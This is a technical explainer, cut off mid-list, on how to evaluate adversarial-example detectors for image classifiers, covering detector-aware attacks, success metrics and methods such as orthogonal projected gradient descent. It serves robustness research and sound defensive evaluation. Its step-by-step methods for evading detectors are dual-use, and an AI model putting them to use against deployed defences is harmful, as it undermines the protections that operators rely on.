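# Testing whether an attack on an adversarial-example detector takes the detector into account

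## Detectors, and attacks that do or do not know about them

An adversarial-example detector works alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs that someone appears to have manipulated to make the model err. The system then rejects those inputs. Researchers who propose a detector normally report what share of manipulated inputs it flags, but that figure depends heavily on how the attacker made the inputs. A detector that flags nearly every input from an attack aimed only at the model can miss almost all inputs from an attack aimed at both the model and the detector.

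### Classifiers, adversarial examples and the budget

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each described by three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A classifier takes in these numbers and returns a class, such as "truck" or "airplane". In a neural network, the early layers turn the pixel values into internal features, and the last layer, the readout, turns the features into one score per class. The network returns the class with the highest score. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small test pictures in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so a classifier for them takes in 3,072 numbers.

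*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a changed copy of an ordinary input that stays close to the original and that the classifier gets wrong. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong class beforehand. The largest change the attacker may make is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that this limit rests on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter the input's true class, so the classifier's answer should not change either.

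A common limit for attacks on images is to change each value by at most 8/255 of its full range. A pixel whose red value is 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the red value is 3, it may end up anywhere from 0 to 11, since no value can fall below 0. All 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may move this far at once. This is a limit on the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. Other studies limit the Euclidean distance, L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. The two measures permit different attacks, because an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in a handful of pixels.

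To find an adversarial example, the attacker first chooses a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the workhorse of the field, then repeats three steps from the original image or from a random point within the budget:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, it shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
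2. Move every value a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Return any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range.

In symbols, with $x_k$ for the image after $k$ rounds, $y$ for the true class, $\alpha$ for the step size and Proj for the return to the allowed region,

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_k} L(x_k, y))\big).$$

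If the red value again starts at 120, with a step of 2/255 and a gradient that always points upward, it goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would bring it to 130, so the projection puts it back at 128. The number of rounds varies widely. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used 80 to test their detector in *Learning to Verify*, while Tramèr and colleagues mention 1,000 as an example.

### What a detector adds

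One way to resist such attacks is to train the classifier on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. That takes a lot of computation and may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes detection as attractive by comparison because the defender can attach a detector to an existing classifier without retraining it, and can adjust the detector's sensitivity.

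A detector usually computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The score might reflect the classifier's confidence or the distance between the input's internal features and those of ordinary images, or it might come from a second neural network trained on examples of attacks. The threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. *Learning to Verify* sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of ordinary images, which gives a false positive rate of about 5%. A detection rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every input would detect every attack.

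A detector makes the attacker's job harder by requiring joint success, meaning one input, within the budget, that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through. There might be far fewer such inputs than plain adversarial examples, or none at all. Anyone who proposes a detector is relying on something like this, and an evaluation has to test whether it is true.

### Three attackers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection schemes from seven papers. They considered three attackers who differ in what they know about the detector, a division they adopted from earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues.

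| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How the attack proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | The classifier, but not that a detector exists | Attack the bare classifier |
| Limited knowledge | The type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data | Train a substitute in the same way, attack it, and try the results on the real system |
| Perfect knowledge | The detector and all its parameters | Attack the classifier and the detector directly |

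The zero-knowledge attacker runs an oblivious attack, which does not use the detector. The other two attackers run detector-aware attacks, which use the detector's design, output or gradients to search for adversarial examples. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses the term "detector-aware" for attacks that try to cause misclassification and evade the detector at the same time. "Adaptive attack" is a broader term for any attack designed for the particular defence under test, so an adaptive attack on a detection defence has to be detector-aware.

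An attacker can know everything about a detector without using that knowledge in the attack, which matters when reading evaluations. For example, someone may have complete access to a detector, write "white-box attack" in the paper, and then run PGD on the classifier alone. That attack is oblivious even though the attacker has perfect knowledge. The terms "oblivious" and "detector-aware" are therefore best used to describe the search itself, rather than what the attacker knows.

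Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluations assume by default that the attacker knows how the whole defence works. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the design secret. A defender may still keep something small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, as long as it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

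### The detector of Grosse and colleagues

One of the ten schemes shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added a class for adversarial examples to the classifier. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the network therefore had eleven classes, one for each of the ten digits and one for adversarial examples. They trained an ordinary classifier, generated adversarial examples against it, labelled these with the eleventh class, and trained a new network on both the digits and the adversarial examples. The new network wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of ordinary digits.

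In their own tests, they computed attacks directly against the defended network, so the attacks were not oblivious, but both methods they used were fairly weak. The network flagged over 99% of the examples from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, and about 84% of those from a method that alters a few pixels one after another. They acknowledge in a footnote that stronger, optimisation-based attacks succeed but require more computation.

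Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence and trained it on examples from their own, stronger attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. They first tested it against a zero-knowledge attacker by generating adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and feeding them to the defended one. The defended classifier flagged 98.5% of them and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% succeeded.

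Then they ran the same attack on the defended network itself, and it succeeded every time. They needed no new technique, because the detector was simply one more class in the network. An attack that pushes the image into the class "7" has, by doing so, kept it out of the class "adversarial". (When the detector is a separate model, the attacker has to build a loss function that combines the two, which takes more care.)

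The 100% has to be read alongside the size of the changes, because this attack had no fixed budget and anyone can turn a 3 into a 7 with unlimited changes. By that measure, the detector added very little protection. The mean L2 distance from the original image rose by about 10%, from 2.05 for the undefended classifier to 2.26 for the defended one. Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice the manipulation of MNIST images at a distance of around 3.8.

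An attacker with limited knowledge also succeeded. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one defended network for the attacker and another for the defender, and attacked the first to fool the second. This worked 98% of the time at a mean distance of 5.3. Changes of that size are probably visible, but the same procedure without any detector needed a mean distance of 5.1 for the same success rate, so the defence increased the distance by only about 4%.

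MNIST is a very easy dataset, the detector is nine years old, and evaluation habits have since changed. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that came with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But the underlying problem remains. In the *Learning to Verify* experiments of November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four standard detectors with PGD on three image datasets, with a budget of 8/255. Between 97% and 100% of the examples that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. Their new detector, trained against detector-aware attacks, did better but still let through 51–57%.

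That experiment has no oblivious attack for comparison. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) provides a rough comparison, using a detector that examines how strongly an image matches a bank of general text prompts. On CIFAR-10, a random adversarial image made with PGD scored higher than a random clean image 98.9% of the time when the attack ignored the detector, and 82.4% of the time in a separate experiment where the attack was optimised with the detector in mind. Guessing would give 50%. The two experiments followed different protocols, so the change in attack may not explain the whole drop.

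### What a successful attack proves and a failed one does not

A claim of robustness covers every input within the budget. Carlini and colleagues call this a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. One input that achieves joint success under the stated conditions is a counterexample, however the attacker found it. An oblivious attack that succeeds at a substantial rate is therefore enough to refute the defence. Six of the ten schemes Carlini and Wagner tested turned out to be much less effective than believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker. They tested one scheme, which adds an eleventh class for adversarial examples, on CIFAR-10, although its inventors had made no claim for that dataset. Catching 70% of oblivious attacks there meant flagging 40% of ordinary images.

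A failed oblivious attack is almost no evidence that a detector is robust. At 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the budget can contain as many as $17^{3072}$ different images. An 80-step run of PGD visits 80 of them, and can still succeed because it follows the gradient. In an oblivious attack, that gradient comes from the classifier alone, so it doesn't guide the search towards inputs that the detector would let through. On MNIST, such inputs existed for every image that Carlini and Wagner attacked, typically only slightly farther from the original than the ones the oblivious attack found, but the oblivious attack missed nearly all of them.

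Carlini and colleagues therefore call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and see no justification for studying the zero-knowledge attacker as a threat model. They add that Carlini and Wagner included that attacker in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even against it. The two regretted not making this explicit, and discouraged others from citing their paper to justify tests against such an attacker.

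The failure of one detector-aware attack does not show that a detector can withstand others. Another of the ten schemes measures how much a network's answers vary when parts of it are randomly switched off. It still detected 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first detector-aware attack, but a different loss function raised the attack's success against the same scheme to 98%. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences that they studied in 2020, although almost all the defences' designers had done an adaptive evaluation themselves.

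Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that a failed attack may mean either that the defence is robust or that the attack is too weak to find adversarial examples that do exist. The attack may be weak because, for example, its step size is poor or a component of the defence disrupts the gradients. If the defence includes a detector, the attack may also have failed because it didn't take the detector into account. Rerunning the attack on the same defence can't show which explanation is right, since nobody knows beforehand whether adversarial examples exist.

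A control test runs the attack on a case where the answer is known. Zimmermann and colleagues modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the perturbation budget, then check whether the attack finds it. If it doesn't, the model's robustness cannot be the reason. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test, so for detection defences they add a second version with the attack's goal reversed.

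## Stating the claim and deciding what counts as success

We can't judge whether an attack on a detector succeeded until we define what the detector should prevent. Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, because without one a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible or trivial to refute. A detection defence must also specify the detector's threshold and what happens to inputs the system rejects.

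### The terms of the claim

An attack counts against a defence only if it stays within the defender's stated budget. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5. Defeating it with L∞ changes of just under 0.1 is useful but does not refute the claim, because such changes can reach an L2 distance of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image.

The budget also has to be small enough that the perturbation doesn't change the input's true class. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, discusses an MNIST detector by Raghuram and colleagues with an L2 budget of 8.9. That is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Within that budget, an attacker can often replace a 3 with an ordinary 8, leaving nothing adversarial to detect.

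The default assumption is that the attacker knows everything except small, replaceable secrets. Choosing the attacker's goal takes more thought. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, ran only targeted attacks, with a wrong class picked at random as the target for each image. They write that untargeted attacks are generally about ten times easier, so if the targeted ones succeed, the untargeted ones certainly will. Targeted attacks are therefore a good way to show that a defence is broken, but a low targeted success rate doesn't show that it is robust, because an untargeted attack might do far better. A claim that attackers can't cause any error at all needs an untargeted attack behind it. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. The makers of a malware filter, for example, may worry only about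 malicious programs that pass as harmless.

The defender chooses the detector's threshold, which Bryniarski and colleagues write as φ. A lower φ catches more attacks but rejects more ordinary inputs. The defender should set φ on ordinary inputs before the attack runs, because a threshold chosen after seeing the attacked inputs will suit that particular attack. Many papers use the threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the detection rate at 1% as well, so readers can compare defences.

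Papers often leave out how much harm a rejection does. If the system asks the user to take another photo, the harm may be very small, but a moderation system that blocks an honest message does some harm. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack on text classifiers that alters a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right answer. On a set of 1,000 news texts, one detector wrongly flagged 685, and the classifier had labelled 673 of those correctly. The detector would have flagged some of the 685 even without the attack. By the usual definition, none of these is a successful attack. If rejections are harmful, the claim has to cover attackers who want to cause them.

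### Counting joint successes

Yun and colleagues distinguish three quantities, starting from the inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. Classification success is the share of these inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Conditional evasion is the share of those errors that the detector misses. The joint success rate is the share of all the starting inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector misses. The robust accuracy of the whole system is one minus the joint success rate.

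Suppose an attacker starts from 1,000 such images, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 560 | 340 | 900 |
| Classifier right | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 images, the attack fooled the classifier on 900, and the detector flagged 600. The joint success rate is 34%, because 340 images both fooled the classifier and went unflagged. The 60 unflagged images in the second row don't count as successes, since the classifier still labeled them correctly. Conditional evasion is 340 out of 900, or 38%, and the system's robust accuracy is 66%.

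The totals alone do not determine the joint count. With 900 errors and 600 flags, it could be anywhere from 300 to 400. With 500 of each, it could be anywhere from 0 to 500. It would be 0 if the detector flagged exactly the images that fooled the classifier, and 500 if it flagged only images that did not. An evaluator therefore has to check both conditions on each image.

The success rate also depends on which inputs are in the denominator. Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 successful targeted examples for each evaluation and measured how many the detector caught, so their figures are conditional evasion rates. Their attacks nearly always fooled the classifier, so the joint success rate would probably be similar. The two rates can differ more for an attack that gives too much weight to evading the detector, because it may stop fooling the classifier.

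*TriScore* (2026) proposes a detector for inputs unlike the training data and tests it with an attack whose weight λ sets how much evading the detector counts relative to fooling the classifier. It measures joint success at a 5% false positive rate. For ResNet-50, joint success was 77.0% with λ at 0, which makes the attack oblivious to the detector. It rose to 96.0% with λ at 0.25 and fell to 24.2% with λ at 4. Across the four networks tested, the oblivious attack reached 16–77% and the best detector-aware attack reached 86–99%. On three of the four, the attack with the highest weight did worse than the oblivious attack. Someone who tried only that weight could truthfully have reported a detector-aware attack, but the detector would have looked much stronger than it was.

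Like a detection rate, Yun and colleagues' robust accuracy needs to be reported with the false positive rate, since a detector that rejects everything would score 100%. Under Tramèr's definition, that detector scores zero, because a defence is robust on an image only if it accepts and correctly classifies the unmodified image, and also rejects or correctly classifies every modified image within the budget.

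Bryniarski and colleagues use a measure called SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's false positive rate is N%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images reached the target class and the detector flagged none, or that all of them reached it and the detector flagged 6%. If the attack in the table above was targeted and the false positive rate was 5%, its SR@5 was 34%.

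They used the measure to re-examine four published detectors with two new attacks, which alternate between targeting the classifier and the detector. The table gives the better of the two attacks' results for each detector except the last, on which they ran only one attack. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 1% of its range.

| Detector | Success rate in original evaluation | SR@5 | SR@50 |
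|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% |

At the more common budget of about 8/255, SR@5 was 100% for all four. The SR@50 column is an extreme case, since a detector with a 50% false positive rate rejects half of all ordinary inputs. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the steganalysis detector with a simpler final stage, so that comparison is a little less direct than the other three.

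### Accuracy and area under the curve

Many papers summarise a detector's performance in one number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of inputs that the detector correctly classifies as ordinary or adversarial. Carlini and Wagner object that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful or worthless. Suppose a test set has 500 ordinary and 500 adversarial images. One detector flags 100 of the adversarial images (20%) and none of the ordinary ones. Another flags 450 of the adversarial images (90%) but also 350 of the ordinary ones (70%). Both classify 600 of the 1,000 images correctly, so both have an accuracy of 60%.

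The other common summary is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But the AUC averages over all thresholds, while a deployed system uses only one.

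If a detector scores 10% of ordinary images above every adversarial image and the other 90% below every adversarial image, its AUC is 0.90. But at a 5% false positive rate, the threshold lies above every adversarial image, so the detector catches no attacks. A second detector might score 20% of adversarial images above every ordinary image and be unable to distinguish the rest from ordinary images. Its AUC is only 0.60, but at the same false positive rate it catches 24% of attacks (the 20%, plus 5% of the remaining 80%).

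The honeypot detector shows that a high AUC can mean little when the attack is weak. Bryniarski and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.994 against the single-step fast gradient sign method, but their own attacks succeeded every time at a 5% false positive rate. Under those attacks, the detector's ROC curve rose above the line for random guessing only at false positive rates over 70%. A detector with that many false positives is unusable, but that part of the curve still adds to the AUC.

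Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole ROC curve for any defence that rejects inputs, so that readers can look up the result at the threshold that matters to them. They can't do this from the AUC alone. When Tramèr converted published detection results into robust accuracies, he had to leave out papers that reported only an AUC.

### How many alarms are real

Even an honest detection rate at a fixed threshold says little about what an alarm means, because that also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks, has a false positive rate of 5%, and faces one attack per 1,000 inputs. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks, and it flags 99 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

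$$\frac{99}{99 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%.$$

An analyst who reviewed every alarm would check about 51 for each attack. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

Test sets hide this problem when they contain as many attacks as ordinary inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests a detector that protects vision-language models on such a balanced set. The paper sets the threshold for a 2% false positive rate and reports precision, the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught 99% of attacks at that false positive rate would have a precision of 98% on a balanced set, but below 5% if only one input in 1,000 were an attack.

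The base rate has no effect on the joint success rate, which describes what happens once someone attacks, but it does affect whether acting on the alarms is practical. The attacker also has some influence over the base rate. Flooding the system with inputs that set off the detector, as in *RedHerring Attack*, can leave the analysts too busy to notice the input that matters.

### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

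A precisely stated claim can be judged before anyone runs an attack. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2. Robust classifiers have been tested much harder than detectors, so the detector's claim can be compared with what the best classifiers achieve at ε/2.

Start with a classifier and detector that together are robust at distance ε on an image $x$ of class $y$. In Tramèr's sense, this means that the system accepts $x$ and assigns it to $y$, and that it either rejects any image within ε of $x$ or assigns it to $y$. The new classifier never rejects anything. Given an image $z$, it works as follows:

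1. Run the system on $z$. If the system accepts $z$, return the class it gives.
2. If the system rejects $z$, search all the images within ε/2 of $z$ for one that the system accepts, and return the class of that image. If there is none, guess.

Now let an attacker change $x$ into some $z$ at a distance of at most ε/2. If the system accepts $z$, the class must be $y$, because $z$ is well within ε of $x$. If the system rejects $z$, the search is sure to find something, because $x$ itself lies within ε/2 of $z$ and the system accepts $x$. The search may come across a different accepted image $w$ first, but

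$$d(x, w) \le d(x, z) + d(z, w) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so $w$ is also within the original budget. The system is robust there and accepts $w$, which means that it assigns $w$ to $y$. The new classifier is right in every case.

This holds for each image separately. If the system is robust on 90% of images at 8/255, the new classifier is robust on at least 90% of them at 4/255, and it is at least as accurate on ordinary images. Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The proof uses the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks such as adversarial stickers, whose size is usually measured by counting adjacent changed pixels, because that measure doesn't obey the inequality.

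A similar construction works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2 of it. The detector's accuracy on ordinary images may drop to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr applied the first result to 14 published detectors. Few of the papers reported robust accuracy directly, so for the others he took the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate as an upper limit on the robust error. For Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.

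Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best at the time, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. One of the twelve was the eleven-class MNIST network of Grosse and colleagues. The two exceptions were the detectors by Roth and colleagues (66%, against 79% for the best classifier at half the distance) and by Jha and colleagues (30% against 55%). Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. Some of the researchers may never have meant to claim that much, but a reader who takes a detection rate as evidence of robustness makes the same assumption as Tramèr.

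Showing that a claim about a detector is implausible does not disprove it, because the new classifier is impossibly slow. At a detector budget of 8/255, step 2 searches among up to $9^{3072}$ images. A good detector could therefore exist even if nobody can build an equally good classifier that runs in reasonable time. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use unlimited computation at prediction time to gain robustness. The limit seems to be data, since classifiers trained on adversarial examples already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on new ones. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so he finds the claim about the detector as surprising as the corresponding claim about the classifier would be.

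That is a judgement about the state of the field, and evidence since 2021 mostly supports it. Purification methods spend extra computation repeatedly removing noise from an image before classifying it. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, cite a robust accuracy of 71.29% for one of them on CIFAR-10, which is good but no better than the best ordinary robust classifiers. More computation during training improves robustness, but slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching people on CIFAR-10 would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

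The figure to compare against has changed since Tramèr's survey. In April 2026, the best known robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, was 73.71%. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and adds results from stronger attacks where it has them. Those results can change the ranking near the top. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that model lowers that to 73.10%. Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% for a classifier with random internal states, using a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, and say that their figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

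By Tramèr's argument, detector claims at 16/255 should be compared with 73.71%, the top classifier's robust accuracy at 8/255. Most detector papers use 8/255, so their claims should be compared with the best classifier at 4/255, but the leaderboard has no CIFAR-10 ranking for that budget. The top classifier must score at least 73.71% at 4/255, because a smaller budget can't lower its accuracy, and at most 93.68%, its accuracy on unmodified images. An evaluator who needs a more precise number can run AutoAttack on that classifier at 4/255.

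Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector easily passes this check. It lets through 51–57% of successful attacks and has a 5% false positive rate, which together convert to a robust accuracy of less than 44%. Passing only means that the claim is modest enough to be believable, and the claim could still be wrong if the attack used to test the detector was weak.

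## Building an attack that targets the detector as well as the classifier

Bryniarski and colleagues explain why it is harder to find an image that fools both the classifier and the detector than one that fools only the classifier. PGD can return an image to the perturbation budget by clipping its pixel values, but there is no similarly simple way to make the detector accept the image. The attacker therefore has to account for the detector in the loss or in the choice of steps. Tramèr and colleagues call the loss the key component of any adaptive attack.

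For a targeted attack, let $L$ be a loss that decreases as the classifier's output moves towards the target class $t$, and let $g$ be the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious images. The attacker wants to lower both.

### Adding the two goals together

The usual approach adds them up, with a weight λ for the detector:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(x', t) + \lambda\, g(x'), \qquad x' \text{ within the budget}.$$

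PGD can minimise this sum like any other loss, but the attacker has to choose λ. $L$ and $g$ may have very different scales, so the effect of a weight of 1 is hard to predict. An attack that weights the detector too heavily can do worse than one that ignores it, as happened on most networks in the *TriScore* experiments. A weight that suits the end of the search may also be wrong for the beginning.

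Carlini and Wagner avoided this weight when they attacked a detector by Gong and colleagues, a separate network trained to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. They combined the classifier's scores $Z_F$ for its $N$ classes with the detector's output $Z_D$, which is positive when it flags an image, into one function $G$ with $N+1$ classes. The first $N$ scores are the classifier's own, and the extra class, "adversarial", gets the score

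$$G_{N+1}(x) = \big(1 + Z_D(x)\big)\, \max_{1 \le k \le N} Z_{F,k}(x).$$

Suppose the highest class score is 10. If the detector outputs 0.2, the extra class scores 12, so $G$ returns "adversarial". If the detector outputs −0.2, the extra class scores 8, so $G$ returns the classifier's answer. As long as the highest class score is positive, $G$ returns "adversarial" exactly when the detector flags the image. An ordinary targeted attack on $G$ therefore has to fool both networks. On MNIST, this attack succeeded every time, at a mean L2 distance of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without a detector.

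The same function also defeated a detector by Metzen and colleagues that reads the classifier's inner layers. On CIFAR-10 the mean distance rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still couldn't see the changes.

Carlini and Wagner chose this form of $G$ because it is mostly linear in the networks' scores. Their attack minimises the distance from the original plus a constant $c$ times the loss. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of $c$ can keep the two terms balanced throughout.

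### The dropout detector

That problem explains why Carlini and Wagner's first detector-aware attack on the dropout detector failed. The detector, by Feinman and colleagues, runs an image through the network 30 times with random parts switched off and flags the image if the variance of the class probabilities, $U(x)$, exceeds a threshold τ. It caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's oblivious examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

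In the failed attack, they reused $G$ with $U(x) - \tau$ in place of the detector's output, and the detector still caught 60% of the results. They traced the failure to computing $U$ from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, whereas the raw class scores usually vary by only one. No constant $c$ suited the whole search, so gradient descent rarely found a solution.

For the second attack they dropped $U$ from the loss. They drew $K$ random dropout patterns, froze each one to get $K$ fixed networks, and minimised the average of the ordinary attack loss over all of them. If all of these networks return the target class, a network with a new random pattern will probably return it too, and the variance will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The mean distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it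 rose fivefold to 1.1, which is still invisible.

Averaging the loss or its gradient over random draws is now the standard treatment for random components, under the name expectation over transformation.

### Wasted perturbation

A weighted loss can also fail by optimizing one goal further than necessary. Suppose the detector flags scores above 0, and the attack lowers the score to −5 while the classifier still gives the right answer. A score of −0.1 would have been enough to evade the detector. The extra pixel changes used up part of the budget without bringing the image closer to fooling both models. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste.

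Carlini and Wagner had already attacked another detector, by Feinman and colleagues, which flags images whose internal features lie in a region with few training images. The detector term in Carlini and Wagner's attack falls to zero once the image looks at least as typical as the median training image, so the attack gains nothing by making the image more typical than that. They also split the search into two phases, first finding a misclassified image and then starting from that image to evade the detector, which let them use a different constant in each phase.

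Wasted effort in an attack can be harder to spot when a defence has several detectors. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined a defence by Yin and colleagues that has one detector per class, where only the predicted class's detector decides whether to reject the image. In the original adaptive attack, once the classifier was wrong, the loss rewarded high scores from the detectors for any of the wrong classes, including detectors that did not affect the decision. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target class, altered the image until the classifier favoured that class by a small margin, and then optimised only against that class's detector. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

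### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues devised two attacks that need no λ. In one, selective gradient descent, the attacker checks the classifier's output before each step. The step follows the gradient of $L$ alone if the output isn't yet the target class, and the gradient of $g$ alone if it is.

Its weakness is that the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. A step that helps fool the classifier then makes the image more suspicious to the detector, the next step reverses this, and the search can go back and forth without fooling both.

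Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that would undo earlier progress. Moving a small distance η against a direction $d$ changes the detector's score by about $-\eta\, d \cdot \nabla g$, so the score stays roughly constant if $d \cdot \nabla g = 0$. To find such a direction, start from $\nabla L$ and subtract some multiple $a$ of $\nabla g$:

$$(\nabla L - a \nabla g)\cdot \nabla g = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}.$$

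The term $a\nabla g$ is the projection of $\nabla L$ on $\nabla g$, and the step for fooling the classifier is

$$d = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\, \nabla g.$$

Once the classifier returns the target class, $L$ and $g$ swap roles.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, with $\nabla L = (1, 0)$ and $\nabla g = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Their dot product is −0.8 and $\nabla g$ has length 1, so $a = -0.8$ and the step is $(1, 0) + 0.8\,(-0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)$. The table lists the changes in $L$ and $g$, as multiples of η, for this step and other choices.

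| Rule | Direction $d$ | Change in $L$ | Change in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | (1, 0) | −1 | +0.8 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | (0.6, 0.3) | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Orthogonal | (0.36, 0.48) | −0.36 | 0 |
| Formula as printed in 2021 | (1.8, 0) | −1.8 | +1.44 |

Although the weighted sum includes the detector, this step makes detection more likely. At λ = 0.8 it would match the orthogonal step, and between 0.8 and 1.25 it would lower both $L$ and $g$. So while the attack is working on the classifier, the orthogonal rule amounts to a weighted sum with λ recalculated at every step.

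The last row comes from an error in equation 6 of the 2021 preprint, which subtracts the projection of $\nabla g$ onto $\nabla L$ instead of the projection of $\nabla L$ onto $\nabla g$. The result is always a multiple of $\nabla L$, so the subtraction does nothing to keep the step from raising $g$. The step should be orthogonal to $\nabla g$, as the sentence below the equation correctly states. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) reprints the formula with the same reversal. Anyone implementing the attack can catch the error by checking that the dot product of the step and $\nabla g$ is zero.

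Even a correct implementation can lose this property later, because the usual form of PGD for L∞ budgets keeps only the sign of each value. This turns (0.36, 0.48) into (1, 1), and a step against that direction raises $g$ by 0.2η. The rule also gives no step when the two gradients are exactly opposed, because the subtraction leaves nothing.

### Four detectors broken this way

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the two attacks on four published detectors, each of which looks for a different sign of manipulation:

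- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that make certain perturbations very easy to find. An attacker who follows the gradient tends to fall into the trap, and the detector recognises the resulting internal activity.
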